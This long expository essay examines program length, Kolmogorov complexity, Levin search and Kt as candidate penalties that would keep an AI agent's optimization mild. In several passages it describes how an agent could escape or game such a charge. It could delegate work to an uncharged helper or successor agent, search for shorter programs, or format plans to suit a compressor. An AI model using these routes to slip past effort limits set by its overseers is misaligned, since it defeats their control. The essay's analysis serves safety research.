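# Program length and running time as prices on an AI agent's computation

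## Why an agent might be charged for its computation, and what a charge must do

Algorithmic information theory is the branch of computer science that measures data by the programs that produce it. Its best-known quantity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given piece of data. The mathematician Leonid Levin later defined a quantity that also includes the logarithm of the program's running time. Both grew out of work on randomness, prediction and search. They bear on AI safety because, if an AI agent can do harm by pursuing its goal too hard, its designers could charge it for effort. A charge needs a unit, and program length and running time are natural candidates.

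### Painting one car pink

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. The usual example comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Somebody asks a very capable agent to paint one car pink. The agent's utility function, the score it tries to maximize, is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing in itself. But the agent is never quite sure that the car is pink, since its camera might be faulty, for example, so it maximizes the probability of success. It ranks a plan with probability 0.9999 above one with 0.999, and checking again or painting a spare car always helps a little. If the agent can always find a better plan by using one more erg of energy, it has reason to use all the energy it can reach.

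A threshold is the obvious fix, but it permits mild behaviour without requiring it. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car, so it can also accept a plan with a 0.99999999 chance. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda that lists mild optimization among eight open problems, gives an example in which a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows. Satisficing works if the agent considers easy plans before extreme ones, but nothing guarantees that order. Arbital adds that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximizer is also good enough.

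### A price on effort

An effort penalty makes the agent maximize U − λC instead of U, where U is the original utility, C is a measure of the agent's computation, and λ is the price of one unit of C. Suppose that U is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, C counts computing steps, and λ is one millionth. Raising the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009 to expected utility, which justifies at most 900 steps. Going on to 0.99999 justifies at most 90 more, and 0.999999 at most 9 more. The agent eventually stops unless the number of steps needed for each improvement falls as fast as the improvement's value.

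*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) uses the same form, U = u − μR, where R penalizes an AI for its effects on the world. It recommends a bounded u so that an enormous gain cannot outweigh an enormous penalty. A bound limits computation in the same way. If U, here the utility before the charge, lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing incurs no charge, the agent never uses more than 1/λ units of computation, which is a million steps for the value of λ above. If U is unbounded, there is no such limit.

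All of this presupposes C, which is the hard part. Machine-learning engineers routinely add penalty terms to an objective (regularization), but Taylor et al. write that "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization", so it is also unclear what to penalize. The methods they find in practice are ad hoc. Engineers stop a training run early so that the system does not fit its data too closely, and game developers cap the search depth of computer opponents to keep them beatable. More recently, the training of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) charges for the text the model generates before its answer, at a higher rate for lower effort settings. That charge manages the trade-off between cost and quality, and is not presented as a measure of how hard the model is optimizing.

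Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, observe that reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, typically do not use less computation as they get better at a task. In their experiments, they therefore show agents the cost of computing and let the agents control when to compute. An older line of research takes limited computing power as given. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* studies agents whose programs are the best possible for the hardware they run on. Such an agent still uses all the computation its machine allows, whereas an effort penalty is meant to leave some of that capacity unused.

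Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limits on the amount of optimization an agent does, as in satisficers and quantilizers (agents that pick at random from, say, the best 1% of actions), are unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because they hold back planning even on harmless tasks. It describes training agents over short planning horizons, with an overseer's approval in place of long-run results, as more promising. Any limit on the amount of optimization, including an effort penalty, relies on an intuition that the same document states: an agent needs more optimization to discover a way of cheating its objective than to discover the behaviour its designers intended. The case for a charge seems to depend mainly on whether this is true. Where it is, some level of charge should rule out the cheat but still allow the intended plan. In the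 paper-clip case the intuition fails, and no choice of C can fix this, because the extreme plan is the first to come up and takes almost no computation to find.

### Output, program or run

Charging an agent for its computation could mean charging for its output, its program, or one run of that program. For a route planner, these three charges can differ widely. The survey *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) compares methods for finding the shortest travel time between two points on a road map of Western Europe with 18 million vertices (roughly, road junctions).

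| Method | Preparation | Storage | Vertices scanned per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | none | 0.4 GiB | 9,326,696 | 2.2 seconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | 5 minutes | 0.4 GiB | 280 | 110 microseconds |
| Table of all answers | 145.5 hours | 1,208,359 GiB | none | 0.06 microseconds |

Dijkstra's algorithm works outward from the starting point, nearest junctions first, until it reaches the destination. Contraction hierarchies add shortcuts to the map beforehand, so a query can skip most minor roads. The table is an estimate for a machine that would need more than a petabyte of memory.

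The three methods return the same travel time, so a charge on the output is the same for all of them. Any journey under 18 hours, counted in seconds, fits in 16 binary digits. A charge on the program is lowest for Dijkstra's algorithm, which takes a page of code, and highest for the table if the stored answers count as part of the program. A charge on the run reverses that order. It is highest for Dijkstra's algorithm, by a factor of millions, and close to zero for the table. An instruction to "use less computation" therefore does not specify which of the three to install.

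Measures in algorithmic information theory also apply to different objects. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for an output, is a property of the output rather than of the program the agent ran, which may not be the shortest. A count of steps is a property of a run. The charge in *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) applies to something close to a run, combining description length with the logarithm of time for one fixed stretch of a language model's thinking.

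### Programs, machines and the Kraft inequality

A program is a finite string of bits (0s and 1s) that a machine reads as instructions, and its length is the number of bits. The machine is usually a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. In one step, it reads a symbol, writes a symbol, shifts along the tape, or changes its internal state. Running time is the number of steps before the machine halts.

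There are infinitely many Turing machines, but some of them are universal, meaning that they can imitate every other. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, put all the machines in a numbered list T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Their universal machine U takes a code i′ for the number i, followed by an input y, and does what the i-th machine would do with y:

U(i′y) = Tᵢ(y)

General-purpose programming languages such as LISP or Java are universal in this sense. Counting bits and steps requires choosing one universal machine or language, called the reference machine.

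U receives i′ and y as one unbroken string of bits and has to find where i′ ends and y begins. If the codes were plain binary strings, 0000 could be 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000. Self-delimiting codes avoid this ambiguity by marking their own ends. A crude way to make one is to write as many 1s as the string has bits, then a 0, then the string. This turns 010 into 1110010, and a string of n bits into one of 2n + 1. Encoding only the string's length this way, then writing the string itself, reduces the total to about n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits. For a million bits of data, this cuts the overhead from a million and one bits to about 41.

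Self-delimiting programs are also called prefix-free, because no program is the beginning (the prefix) of another. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a machine that enforces this. It reads its input tape from left to right without backing up, and the program is defined as whatever the machine has read when it halts. If the machine halts after reading p, it also halts there when more bits follow, so a longer string that starts with p can't be a program. Ordinary languages often have this property; Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the set of correct LISP programs is prefix-free. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Levin and Gács in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975 developed the version of program-length complexity that uses such programs.

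The lengths of self-delimiting programs obey the Kraft inequality. Writing l(p) for the length of program p, and summing over all programs that halt:

Σ 2^(−l(p)) ≤ 1

To prove this, suppose a fair coin flip sets each bit of the machine's tape. The chance that the tape begins with a particular program p is 2^(−l(p)), because each of the program's l(p) bits matches with probability 1/2. No tape can begin with two different programs, since the shorter would then be a prefix of the longer. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. For example, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth code can be added.

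Without this condition, the sum can exceed 1. If every bit string were a program, the two strings of length one would contribute 1, the four of length two would contribute another 1, and the sum would grow without limit. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) warns of a subtler case, in which a language has a stop symbol but still accepts longer strings that continue past it as separate programs. The converse of the inequality also holds. *From Philosophy to Program Size* explains that, given a suitable list of program lengths, one can build a self-delimiting computer with programs of those lengths, provided that the sum is at most 1.

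For a charge on length, the inequality limits how many programs can be short. If a language has a one-bit program for some favoured task, that program uses half the total the inequality allows, leaving room for at most four programs of three bits. A designer can therefore give any particular program a low charge, but not all of them at once. The same bound lets a search procedure divide its time among infinitely many programs and lets 2^(−l(p)) serve as a probability.

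### Four tests for a charge

Whatever C turns out to be, four questions decide whether it can do the work that U − λC asks of it.

1. Does the charge rise with the amount of search?
2. Can anyone measure it?
3. Does it survive a change of arbitrary conventions?
4. Does it catch work moved elsewhere?

The penalty is supposed to discourage search, so search is the first case to consider. Suppose a game program tries every sequence of moves to a given depth. Increasing the depth from 10 moves to 20 alters a couple of characters in the code, so a charge on program length barely changes. If each position offers 30 moves, the running time grows by a factor of 30¹⁰, about 600 trillion. A charge on the output may not change at all, since the deeper search can choose the same move.

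The candidates also differ in how easily they can be measured. A counter inside the route planner gives the exact number of vertices scanned and adds almost no computation. Hutter notes that no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for an output, though it can be approximated from above. Even a step count is known exactly only after the computation has run, so an agent deciding whether to think further needs to forecast it.

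Even in route planning, measurements of computation depend on conventions. Dijkstra's algorithm scans about 33,000 times as many vertices per query as contraction hierarchies, but takes only about 20,000 times as long. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* includes some timings from other computers, which it divides by factors from 0.797 to 2.698 to make them comparable with those from a chosen reference machine. Multiplying every measurement by the same factor does no harm, because λ can be rescaled to compensate. Switching from vertices to microseconds is a problem because it changes the methods' charges relative to each other.

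The last question is whether the charge covers computation that the agent delegates to another program, machine or successor agent. A charge can miss such work even when nothing is trying to evade it. The count of 280 vertices per query for contraction hierarchies leaves out five minutes of preparation, which take as long as roughly 140 queries with Dijkstra's algorithm. If the meter starts only when a query arrives, that preparation goes uncharged. Taylor et al. worry about systems that outsource computation to the physical world, and Arbital worries about an agent that builds a second one to do the hard optimizing because building it takes less effort. Arbital holds that the second agent's optimization has to count against the first, though a successor that is itself equally mild might be acceptable. If C counts only the agent's own steps, raising λ makes the problem worse, because it gives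 the agent more reason to use an uncharged helper.

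## Program length alone: Kolmogorov complexity

The simplest charge that algorithmic information theory offers counts the bits of a program and ignores how long it runs. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity*, introduces the idea with three strings of 24 bits:

- 010101010101010101010101
- 100111011101011100100110
- 110100110010110100101100

A fair coin is equally likely to produce any of the three strings. But the first is 01 repeated twelve times, and the third has a 1 at position i exactly when i has an odd number of 1s in binary. The second seems to have no description shorter than itself.

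Kolmogorov complexity turns this difference into a number. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine:

K(x) = min { l(p) : p outputs x }

Using a different reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y as input. Suppose x is a chess move and y is the board position. A typical position has about 30 legal moves (Shannon, 1950, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*). A program that receives the position therefore needs only a number from 1 to 30, which fits in 5 bits, plus a fixed amount of code to list the legal moves. K(x|y) is thus at most about 5 bits plus the length of that code, however long someone thought about the move.

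Three people independently came up with program length as a measure in the 1960s. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used it for prediction, giving each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the programs that print it. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 article, wanted to measure the information in a single object. Probabilistic information theory requires a set of alternatives, and he doubted that it made sense to treat *War and Peace* as one draw from a set of possible novels. Chaitin (1966), in *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences*, wanted to define a patternless sequence, and measured program size in Turing machine states rather than bits.

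### How large K gets

No string costs much more than its own length, because a program can contain the string and print it. With a self-delimiting code, this gives

K(x) ≤ l(x) + 2 log₂ l(x) + c

where l(x) is the length of x and c covers the print instruction, which is the same for every string.

Most n-bit strings need a program nearly n bits long. There are 2ⁿ such strings, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the strings have K(x) ≥ n − k. In Fortnow's example, k = 10, so for 99.9% of strings the shortest program is at most 10 bits shorter than the string.

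K is also closely related to a probability. If coin flips fill the machine's input tape, the chance that the machine prints x and halts is the algorithmic probability of x:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p that output x

The shortest program contributes 2^(−K(x)) to P(x). Chaitin proved in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975) that all the other programs together raise the total by at most a constant factor, so P(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). For example, if a string has 1,024 programs of 50 bits, they together contribute 2^(−40), so the string must also have a program of about 40 bits, up to an additive constant.

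An effort penalty based on K(x) would therefore increase with the improbability of the output. Ten extra bits mean that random programs print the output about a thousand times less often. This improbability is not a reliable measure of optimization, because some random programs are themselves optimizers, so a heavily optimized plan may not be rare.

### Scoring every plan with a short program

Suppose a plan is a string of n bits. The agent has a world model M, which predicts the result of carrying out a plan, and a utility function U, which scores the predicted result. To optimize as hard as possible, the agent lists every n-bit plan, scores each one with M and U, and outputs the one with the highest score. The argument that K can't restrain this agent goes as follows.

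1. M and U are programs that always finish, so every plan gets a score in finite time.
2. There are 2ⁿ plans, so the list ends. One plan comes out best (in a tie, the first on the list).
3. The loop that goes through the list and keeps the best plan so far is a fixed piece of code, c bits long, whatever M, U and n happen to be.
4. The loop needs nothing else except M, U and n. Their shortest self-delimiting descriptions take K(M) + K(U) + K(n) bits.
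5. Put together, these pieces are one program that prints the best plan, and K(best plan) can't exceed the length of any program that prints it.

Therefore:

K(best plan) ≤ K(M) + K(U) + K(n) + c

The number of plans affects the right-hand side only through K(n), which is small. Hutter gives the bound K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, up to a constant. Lengthening the plans from 100 to 1,000 bits multiplies their number by 2⁹⁰⁰ but raises this bound by less than 5 bits. Hutter also lists the general rule K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), up to a constant. A computation f therefore adds no more complexity than is in its own description, however long it runs.

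The exhaustive program would take too long for anyone to run for any interesting n, but the charge is still low because K only requires that the program exist. An agent that finds the same plan by a clever shortcut gets the same charge, because K(x) depends only on the plan.

A good world model M may be so large that K(M) is a serious penalty, but it is a penalty on knowledge. Two agents with the same M have the same ceiling on program length whether they score ten plans or all of them. If λ, the price per bit, is high enough for K(M) to matter, it favours plans that a cruder model could have produced, and there is no obvious reason why those plans should be milder.

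Penalizing K can even penalize mild behaviour more than maximizing. Suppose M and U together take 10 million bits and each plan is n = 1 billion bits long. The best plan then has a K of at most about 10 million bits, while more than 99.9% of all plans have a K of at least 999,999,990 bits. A quantilizer might use real coin flips to pick from the best 1% of plans. That 1% contains 2ⁿ/100 plans, and fewer than 2^(n−17) programs are shorter than n − 17 bits, so more than 99.9% of the plans it might pick have a K of at least n − 17 bits. The random choice that was supposed to make the quantilizer safe therefore almost certainly gives its plan a K nearly a hundred times that of the maximizer's plan.

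Similarly, an explicit limit increases K because it has to appear somewhere in the program. "Make as many paper clips as possible" is a shorter instruction than "make 1,234,567 paper clips and stop", since the number alone takes about 20 bits.

In his conclusion, Kolmogorov calls it an "important disadvantage" that the theory makes no allowance for difficulty. Some objects have very simple programs, he says, but short programs may need a computation "of a thoroughly unreal duration" to produce them. He planned to study the trade-off between program length and permitted difficulty. According to Fortnow, the shortest program for a string must often be very slow.

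### A table that never searches

Chess offers a case where the long program is the harmless one. Shannon described a machine that follows every line of play to the end of the game and works backward to the best first move. Its program is short, because it consists of the rules of chess and a loop. Its run would cover about 10¹²⁰ variations, which Shannon put at more than 10⁹⁰ years for the first move, at a microsecond per variation. (His figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.)

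He also described a "dictionary" with an entry for each of the roughly 10⁴³ possible positions. The machine looks up the current position and makes the move listed there.

Shannon allowed for a chess master to supply the dictionary's entries. If the master's choices followed no compact rule, the shortest program for the dictionary would be around 10⁴³ bits long, even at one bit per entry. The dictionary player never searches for a better move than the master's, yet a penalty on program length would be among the largest for any chess player anyone could build, while the penalty for exhaustive search would be among the smallest.

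If exhaustive search supplies the entries instead, K of the dictionary drops to the length of the search program, because that program can print the whole dictionary. The dictionary still takes up as much memory as before, so K also does not reflect the difference in memory between storing the dictionary and storing the program that generates it.

### Why no program computes K

A designer who wanted to penalize K could not calculate it, because some programs never halt and no general procedure identifies them. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x can therefore get stuck on a short program that will never print anything.

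No cleverer method works either. Suppose a program did compute K(x) for every x. It could serve as a part in the following program:

- Go through all strings, shortest first and alphabetically within each length.
- Compute K of each one.
- Print the first string with K greater than n, and halt.

No program can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, for every string x. Suppose one could. A new program could then use it in a short loop that checks strings one by one and prints the first whose K is greater than n. Such a string exists for every n, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. Suppose the K-calculator and the loop together take a million bits, and set n to two million. Writing n takes about 30 bits, so the new program is about 1,000,030 bits long. But it prints a string whose shortest program is longer than two million bits, which is a contradiction.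 The same argument rules out a calculator of any size, because n can be made larger and takes only about log₂ n bits to write.

The argument is related to an old paradox about "the smallest positive integer not describable in fewer than fifty words", a phrase that describes the integer in far fewer. Kolmogorov stated in his article, without proof, that no effective calculation exists. According to Vitányi's *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), the first written proof was perhaps in Zvonkin and Levin's *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970). Their theorem is stronger than the version above. It shows that a program that answers only for some strings, and is always correct when it does, can answer for only finitely many. A designer therefore can't make the charge computable by restricting it to some convenient infinite class of outputs.

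### Estimates that can only be too high

K has computable estimates that approach it from above. Vitányi's version takes a string x and a number of steps t, and runs every program of up to l(x) + c bits for t steps. The estimate is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts within those steps, or l(x) + c if none does. Increasing t never raises the estimate, and for large enough t it equals K(x).

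We cannot in general tell when the estimate has reached K(x), because a shorter program that is still running might print x at the next step or run forever. If we had a test for this, we could compute K(x) by increasing t until the test succeeded, which is impossible. Vitányi adds that for any t and any size of error, the estimate exceeds K(x) by more than that error for infinitely many strings x.

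Efficient methods can narrow the search considerably. Vitányi describes work by Teutsch and others showing how to compute, in polynomial time, a list of programs that is sure to include one whose length is within a constant of the shortest program's. The list doesn't identify that program, and trying to find it by running every entry leads to the halting problem again.

High values of K are also hard to prove. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* describes a theorem of Chaitin's about formal theories, which are systems of axioms and rules of proof. If everything such a theory proves is true, it can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds the theory's own complexity by more than a constant. The reasoning resembles the uncomputability proof. A program could search the theory's proofs for one that shows K(x) > n for some x, and then print x. For large n this program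 would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

When an estimate replaces K, the effort penalty is therefore sometimes larger than λK(x) but never smaller. The size of the error varies from plan to plan. For example, two plans may both have a K of 1,000 bits, but the estimator may find the short program for one and assign 50,000 bits to the other. The agent then prefers the first plan for a reason unrelated to effort.

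The two kinds of error also differ in what anyone can prove. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that an explicit program establishes an upper bound on K, but in general no one can certify that the bound is the best possible. An agent can show that its price is too high by producing a shorter program that prints the same plan. An overseer who suspects that a plan should have a high price can't prove that its K exceeds a certain bound, even though nearly all long strings do exceed it.

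A worse problem is that the penalty can reward the computation it is meant to discourage, because the agent can lower it by searching for a shorter program. Suppose λ is a millionth per bit and the agent has a plan with an estimated complexity of 100,000 bits, so the penalty is 0.1. If the agent finds a program of 40,000 bits that prints the plan, the penalty drops to 0.04. The gain of 0.06 is more than sixty times what the agent would get by raising its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. K doesn't count the computation used to find the shorter program. And since the agent can rarely be sure that no shorter program exists, it almost always has some reason to keep looking, much like the agent that keeps checking whether the car is pink.

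Designers can block this by fixing the estimator in advance, with a set number of steps t, and ignoring any programs the agent submits. The choice of t makes the penalty depend on running time again. The exhaustive planner yields a low estimate only if it finishes within t steps, which it won't for plans of any real length. Unless some faster short program prints the best plan, the estimate is then close to the plan's full length. The maximizer no longer gets an absurdly low estimate, but it isn't yet restrained, because a plan picked at random gets about the same estimate.

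### File compressors as a stand-in

A file compressor such as zip is a practical fixed estimator. The compressed file and the decompression program together form a program that produces the original file, so their combined length is an upper bound on K. Hutter reports that compressors have worked well for measuring how similar two files are, and have even been used to reconstruct family trees of languages automatically. He also warns that the accuracy of such approximations is hard to assess, and that most of the theory's theorems no longer hold for them.

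The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) goes further in his online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory*, where he writes that no algorithm approximates K, and that gzip in particular doesn't. Vitányi still uses compressors to approximate K. I think they disagree less than it seems.

Shalizi is right that no compressor has a guaranteed bound on its error for arbitrary strings. Vitányi instead assumes that natural data contain mostly the kinds of regularity that a good compressor finds, and no complicated mathematical constructs such as the digits of π. A short program can print a million digits of π, but a standard compressor finds no pattern in them and needs about 3.3 million bits, or 3.3 bits per digit.

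This assumption is a poor fit for an agent's plans. Like the digits of π, they are results of computation, and zip may be unable to compress the best plan out of 2ⁿ even though a short program generates it. The charge would then depend on the length of the plan's text, and would be the same for extreme and mild plans of equal length. An agent under this charge also has a reason to write its plans in whatever repetitive style zip compresses best. Vitányi mentions an attempt by Bloem and colleagues to make such estimates more rigorous. If the data come from a restricted class of models, a computable estimate exists for which the probability of an error above k bits falls exponentially with k. He notes that they did not supply concrete classes, and the outputs an agent chooses need not fall within one.

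Another way to estimate K is to run huge numbers of small Turing machines, count how often they output each string, and convert that frequency into an estimate using algorithmic probability. Vitányi objects that the conversion is valid only up to a constant, which he puts at well over 100 bits, while the complexities in these experiments are below about 20 bits.

### The length of a known program

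Only the minimum length over all programs is uncomputable. The length of a particular program is the size of its file, which the designers can measure easily and exactly. They could therefore charge for the agent's own program by its length.

An agent normally keeps the same program from one decision to the next, so the program length C in U − λC is constant. Subtracting the same amount from every plan's score doesn't change their order, so the agent picks the same plan, after the same amount of search, as it would without the penalty. The penalty only makes a difference when designers choose which program to install, or when an agent that can rewrite its own code chooses a new one. In both cases it favours the short program that tries everything.

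## Levin search and Kt: why running time enters as a logarithm

A penalty on program length alone favours a short program that tries everything, because it ignores how long that takes. Penalising running time as well would fix this, but program length is measured in bits and running time in steps, so adding them requires a rule for converting steps into bits. Under Levin's rule, doubling the running time adds the same penalty as making the program one bit longer. The rule comes from a procedure that solves problems by blind search over programs.

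### Running every program at once

Suppose two algorithms might solve a problem and we don't know which is faster. Hutter points out that we can run both side by side and stop when either returns an answer, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does this with all programs on the reference machine. Because there are infinitely many, they can't have equal shares of the time. A program of length l(p) gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)), which halves with every extra bit, and by the Kraft inequality the fractions add up to at most 1.

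No real computer can run infinitely many programs in parallel, so the search proceeds in phases. Phase i goes as follows:

1. List every program of length i or less.
2. Run each program p from the beginning for 2^(i−l(p)) steps.
3. If p halts early, use its remaining steps to check whether its output solves the problem.
4. Stop if it does. If no program succeeds, start phase i + 1.

Each new phase doubles the time of every program on the list and adds the programs that are one bit longer.

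| Phase | Steps for a 12-bit program | Steps for a 20-bit program | Upper limit for the whole phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | none | 4,096 |
| 20 | 256 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 262,144 | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 32 | 1,048,576 | 4,096 | 4,294,967,296 |

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives a more general version, in which phase i runs each program for up to 2^i · P(p) steps and P is any probability distribution over programs. Setting P(p) to 2^(−l(p)) gives the schedule above. A designer who expects certain programs to be useful can give them a larger share of the steps.

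### How long the search takes

The last column of the table follows from the Kraft inequality. If every program on the list uses all of its time, phase i takes

Σ 2^(i−l(p)) = 2^i · Σ 2^(−l(p)) ≤ 2^i steps

In a language such as LISP, the syntactically correct programs are prefix-free whether or not they halt, so the limit also covers programs that loop forever. Each phase's limit is twice the one before, so the phases up to phase k together take fewer than 2^(k+1) steps.

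Now suppose that some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, counting the check of its answer. It succeeds in the first phase that gives it at least t steps. That is phase k, where k is l + log₂ t rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds less than 1, so 2^k is less than 2 · 2^l · t, and therefore

total steps < 2^(k+1) < 4 · 2^l · t

The 4 is the product of a factor of 2 for the rounding and another factor of 2 for the earlier phases. The bound leaves out the bookkeeping needed to switch between programs.

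If a 20-bit solver needs 1,000 steps, the search finishes in phase 30, because the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is just under 10. By then it has run fewer than 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) steps. With a 12-bit solver that needs 2²⁰ steps, about a million, it would finish in phase 32, after fewer than 8.6 billion. Being eight bits shorter makes up for a factor of 256 in speed, but the 12-bit solver is about a thousand times slower, so finding it takes roughly four times as long. If both programs solve the problem, the search stops in phase 30, before the 12-bit one has had enough steps to finish.

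The time Levin search takes to find a program depends on the product 2^l · t, where l is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. Running time enters Kt as a logarithm because the logarithm of that product is l + log₂ t. One more bit of length halves the program's share of the search time, so the search has to run twice as long to finish running it, just as it would if the program were half as fast.

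For a whole class of problems, the factor 4 · 2^l stays the same however large the individual problem gets. *Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true. If any program can do this for every formula with n variables in time t(n), a Levin-style search takes nearly the same time, up to a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered that program.

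For a solver of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, the constant factor in Levin search's running time is about 4 × 10³⁰¹. Hutter says that constants of this kind make the search inapplicable in its basic form.

The constant also depends heavily on how the search divides its time. The slides of *Lecture 9. Resource bounded KC* describe a simpler scheme, in which the first machine on a list gets every second step, the second machine gets every second step of those remaining, and so on. The machine at position one million gets a fraction 2^(−1,000,000) of the time. Levin's scheme allocates time by program length, and a self-delimiting code for the number one million takes about 30 bits, so the same machine could get 2^(−30), or about a billionth. The slides call Levin's method "slightly faster", but the difference is slight only in the sense that both factors are constants.

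### Answers must be easy to check

Most programs print nothing useful, so the search has to reject their output automatically. Factoring a large number is a suitable problem because multiplying two proposed factors takes far less time than finding them. Choosing the best first move in chess is unsuitable because a checker would have to confirm that no other move is better, which by Shannon's method means following every line of play to the end of the game.

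A check that takes v steps raises the bound from 4 · 2^l · t to 4 · 2^l · (t + v), where t now counts only the steps that produce the answer. If an agent wants the best of all n-bit plans, then without some theoretical shortcut it must score all 2ⁿ plans to confirm that one is the best. So v is at least 2ⁿ, even if the agent guesses the best plan immediately. If the agent instead wants any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car, v is the number of steps needed to score one plan.

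Levin search is therefore a natural method for a satisficer, and it gives satisficers a definite order for considering plans, which they otherwise lack. That order is not safe, however, because it ranks plans by l + log₂ t, so an extreme plan with a short, fast program comes up before a mild plan that takes more code to specify.

### Kt as the logarithm of the search

Kt complexity turns the search cost into a measure of a string:

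Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t : p outputs x in t steps }

The quantity in braces is the Levin cost of one run, and Kt(x) is the smallest Levin cost among all programs that output x. If the search is for x itself and comparing an output with x takes no time, then by the bound above the search takes fewer than 4 · 2^(Kt(x)) steps. It can't be much quicker, because some short program loops forever and uses its whole share of every phase. Hutter describes Kt as the logarithm of the search's running time, leaving out the time spent checking.

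*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 1984) uses natural logarithms for both terms, giving |p| + ln t, where |p| is the program's length in bits multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.693). For the 20-bit solver that takes 1,000 steps, this gives 13.9 + 6.9 = 20.8. Dividing by ln 2 gives the 30 bits found above, so the two versions differ only in their units.

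Levin also characterizes Kt without mentioning any particular program. An algorithm can list all the strings with Kt equal to n in time eⁿ, or 2ⁿ if Kt is measured in bits. Any other measure with this property can be lower than Kt by at most a constant factor, though the difference can exceed any fixed number of bits.

The earliest published definition of Kt seems to be the one in Levin's 1984 article, according to Allender, Koucký and colleagues in *The Pervasive Reach of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity in Computational Complexity Theory*. They say that Levin developed Kt as a tool for proving the second theorem, on optimal search, in his 1973 paper, but that the paper does not define it. Many papers still date Kt to 1973. For example, Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, place Levin's remarks on the measure in that year. In the 1984 article,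 Levin cites the earlier paper for the search and adds that L. Adleman had expressed related ideas.

Liu and Pass also describe the logarithm as a way to keep the penalty for fast computations small. A program that takes n³ steps adds only 3 log₂ n bits for its running time, or about 30 bits when n is 1,000. They also mention that Kt is convenient because it doesn't require anyone to choose a time limit, unlike the main alternative, which takes the shortest program that finishes within a fixed limit.

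### Descendants of the search

Hutter removed the factor 2^l in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. His algorithm starts from a program p* that is known to compute the right function, possibly very slowly. It then searches through formal proofs for a program p that provably computes the same function and has a provable limit t_p(x) on its running time for input x. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the resulting bound as

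5 · t_p(x) + d · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. For large inputs with an easily calculated time limit, the algorithm is about five times slower than the fastest program whose correctness and speed anyone could prove. It needs no checker, because the proof already guarantees the answer. The cost of searching for proofs has gone into c, which Hutter's guide to the field describes as an even larger constant.

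The fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that provably compute it, a consequence Hutter calls counter-intuitive. Longer programs save at most a finite number of steps. The chess dictionary gains speed from its extra length because chess has a finite number of positions, which a table can cover completely. For a function with inputs of every size, extra length stops helping once the inputs are large enough, though they may have to be larger than any an agent will ever meet.

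Other variants of Levin search are designed to be practical. Hutter credits Schmidhuber with the first practical versions, which use a carefully chosen programming language, take problems in order of difficulty and reuse parts of earlier solutions. If the search can call a stored 1,000-bit solver with a 10-bit instruction, the program it needs is 990 bits shorter, and the bound on search time falls by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰. A measure that covers only the current problem would leave out the computation used to find the stored solver.

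Levin tree search applies the same principle to puzzles and games. It uses a policy, typically a trained neural network, that gives each possible move a probability. Each position has a score d/π, where d is the number of positions on the path to it and π is the product of the probabilities along that path. The search visits positions in order of increasing score and reaches a solution with score c after visiting at most c positions. This bound holds because, in the tree of positions with scores of c or less, the probabilities of the leaves add up to at most 1, and the path to a leaf with probability π contains at most cπ positions. All the paths together therefore contain at most c positions.

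If a solution is 20 moves deep and the policy gives each correct move probability 0.5, the search is guaranteed to find it within about 22 million positions. With a probability of 0.9 per move, the limit is about 170.

### Finding an answer and running the program that gives it

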